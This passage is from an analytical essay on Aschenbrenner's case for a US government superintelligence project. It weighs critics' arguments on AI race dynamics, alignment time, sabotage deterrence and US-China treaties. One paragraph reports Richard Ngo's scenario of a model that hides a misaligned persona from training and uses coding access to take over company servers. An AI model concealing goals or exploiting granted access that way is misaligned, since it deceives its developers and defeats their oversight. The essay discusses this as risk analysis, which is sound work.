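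The officials adopted Aschenbrenner's language without most of his programme. He wanted the state to take charge of the laboratories, whereas the 2025 plan left them alone in the belief that free companies would win. By May 2026, Dubach found, the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the administration had loosened export controls. A government convinced that a year's lead in AI could decide a war would hardly have agreed to sell its rival better chips. "Winning" often meant something more commercial, which one definition quoted by Axios described as the whole world consolidating around American technology.

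Some later steps look more like The Project. The New Atlantis described Stargate, a huge private data-centre venture centred on Texas, as a move towards it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on the military's classified networks. These agreements resemble the contracts with Boeing that Aschenbrenner had in mind, but they are for deploying the companies' AI, not building superintelligence under government direction.

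On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Despite its name, the force's announced work and leadership do not suggest a crash programme or a secret weapons project. It will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, would lead it alongside Clayton.

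### Chinese responses and older causes

Chinese observers follow American policy. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and within three weeks Fudan University published an analysis, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Xinhua, the state news agency, gave a new federal AI task force one neutral sentence in *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). These items support the first half of Hanania's mechanism, that American signals reach China, but they do not show that Chinese leaders then copy American priorities.

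American leaders have talked openly of a race for years, but by December 2026 China still had no visible all-out programme to build superintelligence. This also counts against a simple version of the claim that talk of a race helps to cause one. The effect may be slow, or Beijing may pay more attention to Washington's actions than to its statements.

The chip controls of October 2022 are a more plausible cause of a race than any essay. They came 20 months before Situational Awareness and directly harmed Chinese companies. The physicist Steve Hsu reported after a trip to China that many people there thought the controls had helped Chinese chipmakers by forcing them to coordinate. Gwern had drawn on Hsu's account to argue that China was not racing at all. Larks (2024) reposted that argument in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, and readers supplied a correction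 from Hsu, who said that the Chinese government and industry do plan together to stay at the frontier of AI. Gwern had admitted knowing no Mandarin and not holding the view very strongly.

Hsu's evidence comes from private conversations, so it is weak. He also believes that American officials imposed the controls because they thought AGI was close and wanted China to be behind when it arrived. If so, race thinking did help harden Chinese policy, but Aschenbrenner's essays had nothing to do with it.

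Companies can race without encouragement from governments. Mowshowitz estimated a chance of about 80 percent that the leading laboratories would keep racing on their own. Aschenbrenner uses this rivalry as an argument for The Project.

### Prediction or recommendation

Aschenbrenner's general defence is that he is reporting what will happen. In the chapter on The Project, Situational Awareness describes its main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". Aschenbrenner thinks the government would obviously step in if a company built superintelligence tomorrow, whether or not anyone had written about it.

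Deogin replies that the essays are "performative", meaning that they help to create the situation they are meant to describe. Deogin builds on the work of the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why governments failed to remove existential threats in the twentieth century. Sears found that leaders kept responding to such threats by strengthening their own state in the name of national security, when they could have treated them as dangers to humanity as a whole. On this view, leaders are less likely to treat superintelligence as a danger to humanity if it is presented as a weapon that America must get first.

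Aschenbrenner's own words weaken the defence that he is only forecasting. He writes that if the project is inevitable, "earlier seems better", which is a recommendation about timing. He also told Patel that "we actually need a broad bipartisan understanding" to get The Project. If he thinks the outcome depends on public understanding, and writes to create it, he is doing more than forecasting. This does not make him insincere, and Mowshowitz, who corresponded with him, did not doubt his sincerity.

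The Project may not be inevitable. Hanania points out that Washington let private companies take control of search and social media, even though this gave them enormous power over public opinion. American politics gives opponents many chances to block drastic action, and one of the two main parties regards small government as a goal in itself. Richard Ngo, a former colleague of Aschenbrenner's at OpenAI, thought that frightened leaders might come to see themselves as "all riding the same tiger". David Manheim noted that Aschenbrenner hedges his technical forecasts but tells a single story about geopolitics. In that story, governments see that superintelligence would decide wars but never conclude that it is too dangerous to build. Mowshowitz was less sceptical, giving The Project about a 70 percent chance if the technical forecast was roughly right.

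Hanania wants the United States to tighten security at its laboratories quietly, in case China does launch an all-out effort, and to avoid advertising AI as a national security contest. This would keep laboratory security, the part of Aschenbrenner's programme that even his critics support. Doing it quietly would be hard on the scale Aschenbrenner wants, because protecting laboratories against a hostile state takes public money and probably new laws, and Congress would need to know why.

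## What racing does to safety and to agreement with China

Aschenbrenner and his critics agree that the worst case is a close race in which neither side dares to stop. In Situational Awareness he writes that narrowly winning such a race would probably be "a pyrrhic victory", because the struggle would have brought the world close to destroying itself. He and his critics disagree about whether pursuing a large lead prevents that race or causes it, and about how much the lead would improve safety.

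### What a lead can buy

Aschenbrenner argues that a country can "cash in" its lead for more time when safety requires it, provided the lead is closer to two years than two months. He expects that time to be most useful near the end of the race, when the leader could put millions of automated researchers to work on alignment.

Zvi Mowshowitz calls this "the buffer theory of alignment" and thinks it depends on alignment being moderately hard, so that a rushed effort would fail but a slightly longer one would succeed. If alignment is easy, a hurried developer will get it right anyway, and the effort to build a lead adds danger without any benefit. If it takes decades, or if the first serious mistake is fatal, two extra years will not help. The theory also assumes that safety work done now is worth much less than work done at the end. Mowshowitz thinks this is partly right, and gives about 60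 percent odds that a solution, if one exists, would need time near the end.

His other estimates from June 2024 are just as rough. He gave a 20 percent chance that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem, even a very hard one. He put the chance of solving alignment at about 40 percent with several years to spare and large resources, and about 10 percent with little time. These figures partly support Aschenbrenner, since a long lead would make success about four times as likely. They also imply about a 60 percent chance of failure in conditions that Aschenbrenner considers fairly safe.

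Even the 40 percent assumes that the leader stops. Nobody will know in advance which model is the dangerous one, and Mowshowitz accepts that a pause probably works only once, so a government that stops too early may be unable to stop again when it matters. He also thought it at least 70 percent likely that both governments would be reckless if the race looked close. A race can look close when it is not, as the missile gap did, and a leader that overestimates its rival will not use its lead to pause.

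Richard Ngo described how the automated researchers themselves could be the problem. In his scenario, a model develops a second, misaligned persona during training and conceals it. The company then has the model write its software, which gives the model access to the company's servers. A hostile system would then do much of the work during the months that Aschenbrenner wants to spend on alignment.

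Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, thinks the plan fails with any realistic lead. He agrees with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence is probably only 5 to 15 years away and that the labs do not take the dangers seriously. But he thinks superintelligence built by anything like present methods would be a doomsday device that destroys everyone, including whoever builds it. He could imagine it becoming more than a doomsday device if it were 50 or 150 years away and researchers understood what they were doing. On that scale, it hardly matters whether the lead is two months or two years.

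Bensinger therefore wanted an international ban. As a first step, he proposed confining advanced AI development to a small number of monitored computing centres, with the same rules for every country that signed and no exemptions for governments. Aschenbrenner replies that nobody could get such a ban or make it last. He concedes that "muddling through" is in some sense a terrible plan, but thinks it may be the only one available. Neither man can show how long alignment would take, because nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence. Both a national lead and a negotiated delay would be worth having if it takes a few years, but only the delay could be long enough if it takes several decades.

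A recent delay at Anthropic is a small piece of evidence on whether a leading developer would give up some of its lead for safety. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said the main reasons were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Six weeks would be most of a two-month lead, so competition does not rule out every delay. But it is far short of the six months Aschenbrenner has in mind, and a company can make this choice more easily than a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

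### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments are rational, understand the stakes, and put their own survival first. From these assumptions they derive three dangers: war between great powers, loss of control, and the end of liberal democracy in the winning country.

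The argument about war begins with nuclear deterrence. If superintelligence would let the United States destroy China's nuclear forces, China has a reason to stop the American project before it succeeds. It could attack data centres or chip factories with hackers or conventional weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk, and think that none of them helps the case for racing:

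- **China does not understand what superintelligence means.** In that case it is not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- **The United States hides how close it is.** Its use of power, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers would probably reveal it.
- **China thinks it can still win.** The race is then dangerously close, and the safety buffer is gone.

Aschenbrenner has an answer to the first of these points. He expects Beijing to take AGI seriously later and wants to build the lead before then, so Chinese indifference today does not remove his reason for acting. China's restraint up to December 2026 is consistent with that plan. But the plan only postpones the danger until the Chinese government notices how far behind it is.

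States can also race while denying it. A government can build a data centre openly and hide what it is for, since the same chips can serve customers or train a more powerful model. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead. An American government could claim to want only a general lead while its companies approached superintelligence one commercial product at a time. China might then never see a clear moment to strike. Mowshowitz thinks this uncertainty would keep the conflict cold most of the time, though perhaps not around Taiwan. The uncertainty makes war less certain than *The Manhattan Trap* suggests, but it also makes a treaty harder to enforce, since China could hide its own race in the same way.

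Katzke and Futerman also identify a problem with laboratory security, the part of Aschenbrenner's programme that his critics like best. If spies can steal American research, the American project speeds up the Chinese one. If they cannot, China loses its peaceful way of keeping up and has more reason to attack. This suggests that tight security is more dangerous when a country is also racing, though it does not justify leaving laboratories open to theft.

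The evidence that a rival would attack is weak. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, but players in a game have much less to lose than governments do. Rendall and colleagues make the more modest claim that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Aschenbrenner shares this worry, and points out that 2027, his date for AGI, is also the year by which some analysts expect China to be ready to invade Taiwan.

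Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes loss of control both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. It would also have to improve very fast, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up. Fast progress leaves little time to develop new ways of controlling the system. Aschenbrenner can hardly reject this, since he expects a decade of algorithmic progress in a single year. But the argument shows only that the risk is higher than it would be with slower progress, whereas Katzke and Futerman conclude that it is high, without estimating how likely loss of control is.

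The argument about democracy is a weaker objection to racing in particular. Whoever controlled an American superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as over China, and could use it to stage a coup. When Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar worry, Aschenbrenner answered that Congress and the courts would still act as checks, and that engineers could train the AI systems to follow the Constitution. Mowshowitz found this hopelessly optimistic because neither Congress nor the courts would control the superintelligence. Racing makes the danger worse by adding haste and secrecy, but the same danger would exist if a private company built superintelligence with no foreign rival. Nor does the danger show that Americans would be safer if a dictatorship built it first.

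In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, with results just as bad for the United States. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if the chance of a Chinese superintelligence fell below 10 percent. Mowshowitz's estimate for alignment puts the chance of failure at 60 percent even with years to spare. If that figure replaces the 10 percent, holding back is better unless China is more than 60 percent likely to go ahead. The assumptions that motivate a race therefore make it self-defeating only when combined with a pessimistic view of alignment or confidence that China will hold back.

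Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, their term for the assurance game. This follows only if governments want security rather than dominance. A government that wanted dominance might race even if it were certain that nobody else would. Aschenbrenner says he wants American power to protect freedom, but the Chinese government may find it hard to distinguish that aim from a desire for dominance.

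### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of attack could bring stability. A state racing to build superintelligence should expect rivals to sabotage it, they argue, and neither side gains by starting a project the other can wreck. Sabotage could begin with spying and covert hacking to ruin a training run, and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

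This directly challenges The Project, which would gather America's best researchers and its main secrets in one protected effort. Katzke and Futerman note that such centralisation would make the work more vulnerable to a single attack. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous" while one side still had a chance to disable the other's computers, and he told Patel that the threat of nuclear retaliation would probably protect American data centres. That threat is believable against a missile attack, but much less so against hacking that looks like an ordinary software failure.

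Sabotage is also an unreliable basis for peace. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can recognise an attack, but nobody has agreed how powerful an AI project must be before a rival may disable it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that the scheme would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. A government that misjudged its rival's progress might strike a harmless project or ignore a dangerous one.

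### Breakout and the terms of a deal

Aschenbrenner argues against a treaty by comparing it with nuclear arms control. The agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. If one side had cheated and built more, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating would have gained little. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be much less stable, because the first country to build a few would have everyone else at its mercy. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be unstable in the same way, because if a lead of months is decisive, a country with a secret crash programme could win before anyone responded.

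Aschenbrenner would therefore make the offer only once an American victory was clear. Mowshowitz objects that the terms would humiliate China because they would make American superiority permanent, and that Beijing would have to trust many American promises. By then it would have no way to enforce them. The early nuclear age is not encouraging either. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. The later nonproliferation bargain that Aschenbrenner admires restrained many smaller countries, but it did not stop America's main rival.

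Secrecy about safety could damage trust further. Aschenbrenner told Patel that China should not get alignment research, because it would also help a dictatorship build obedient AI. Mowshowitz replied that this was a good way to ensure "zero cooperation". If a Chinese superintelligence that escaped human control would endanger Americans too, the United States has a strong interest in Chinese developers knowing how to control it.

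Breakout may also be harder than Aschenbrenner claims. Mowshowitz points out that data centres are large physical structures, which other countries could monitor. Katzke and Futerman also suggest informants, outside auditors and controls built into chips. They draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to catch cheating often reveal military secrets. The problem is smallest when inspectors can easily tell forbidden activity from permitted activity and the technology is not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces.

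Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general fails both tests. They think a superintelligence project would pass, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. That distinction was doubtful by 2026, when companies trained their most powerful models for ordinary customers. Better algorithms also weaken any limit on hardware. If they cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a data centre of fixed size could do ten times as much after two years. Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

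Inspections would not have to be perfect, however. In *The Manhattan Trap*, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone scores 2, and the one left behind scores 0. A government should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because racing alone scores only 2. If it scored 9, a government would have to think its rival more likely than not to hold back. Inspections therefore need to be more reliable the more each government values winning alone.

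Mowshowitz put the chance that no good deal exists at 60 percent, and the chance that either none exists or Washington would fail to recognise one at 80 percent. He gave at least even odds that the two countries could, in theory, solve the breakout problem. The odds of a treaty are poor, but they justify trying, since negotiations cost little compared with The Project and the United States could keep its lead while it talked. Mowshowitz's main complaint was that nobody had tried very hard to reach a deal.

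Richard Ngo thought a reckless race was "far less inevitable" than Aschenbrenner had suggested, because the United States and China were not yet in a second Cold War and growing alarm might push their leaders to cooperate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

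### Talks and proposed limits in 2026

The two governments did begin to talk. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described exchanges on AI during trade consultations in September. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". Trump uses the phrase as a name for AI in general, so the difference is less important than it looks. On November 11, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the dialogue had begun.

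The published terms on AI provide for an exchange of views and a way to report incidents, but they do not limit what either country may build. They therefore do not refute Aschenbrenner, who called a safety treaty fanciful but did not say the same of talks. The incident channel could still be useful if it let one government ask the other whether a failure at a data centre was an accident or sabotage.

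Pressure for actual limits came mostly from people in the AI industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that many developers thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no laboratory felt able to slow down alone.

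Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed an international forum that month, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Axios, the United States would lead it, and countries would have to meet its standards for access to the best models and to markets. This resembles Aschenbrenner's bargain, except that the United States would offer it before winning. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, went much further. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power over AI among more companies and countries, which is nearly the opposite of The Project. A delay of about 14 years would also partly meet Bensinger's objection that two years is far too short.

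In November, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on the models themselves. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted the industry to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and prove that their safeguards work before each increase. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond human understanding. On this point they are more pessimistic than Aschenbrenner, who treats alignment as the main thing a lead must secure.

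Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, doesn't fully measure what the model can do. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, can make it more capable without improving its predictions. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a more capable system.

A shared limit would ease the rivalry between American companies, which was one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting The Project. The limit would slow a race with China only if it also covered Chinese laboratories and each country could check the other's models. Perplexity is harder to check than the size of a data centre because an inspector has to test the model itself. A government that regards its best model as a military secret is unlikely to allow that.
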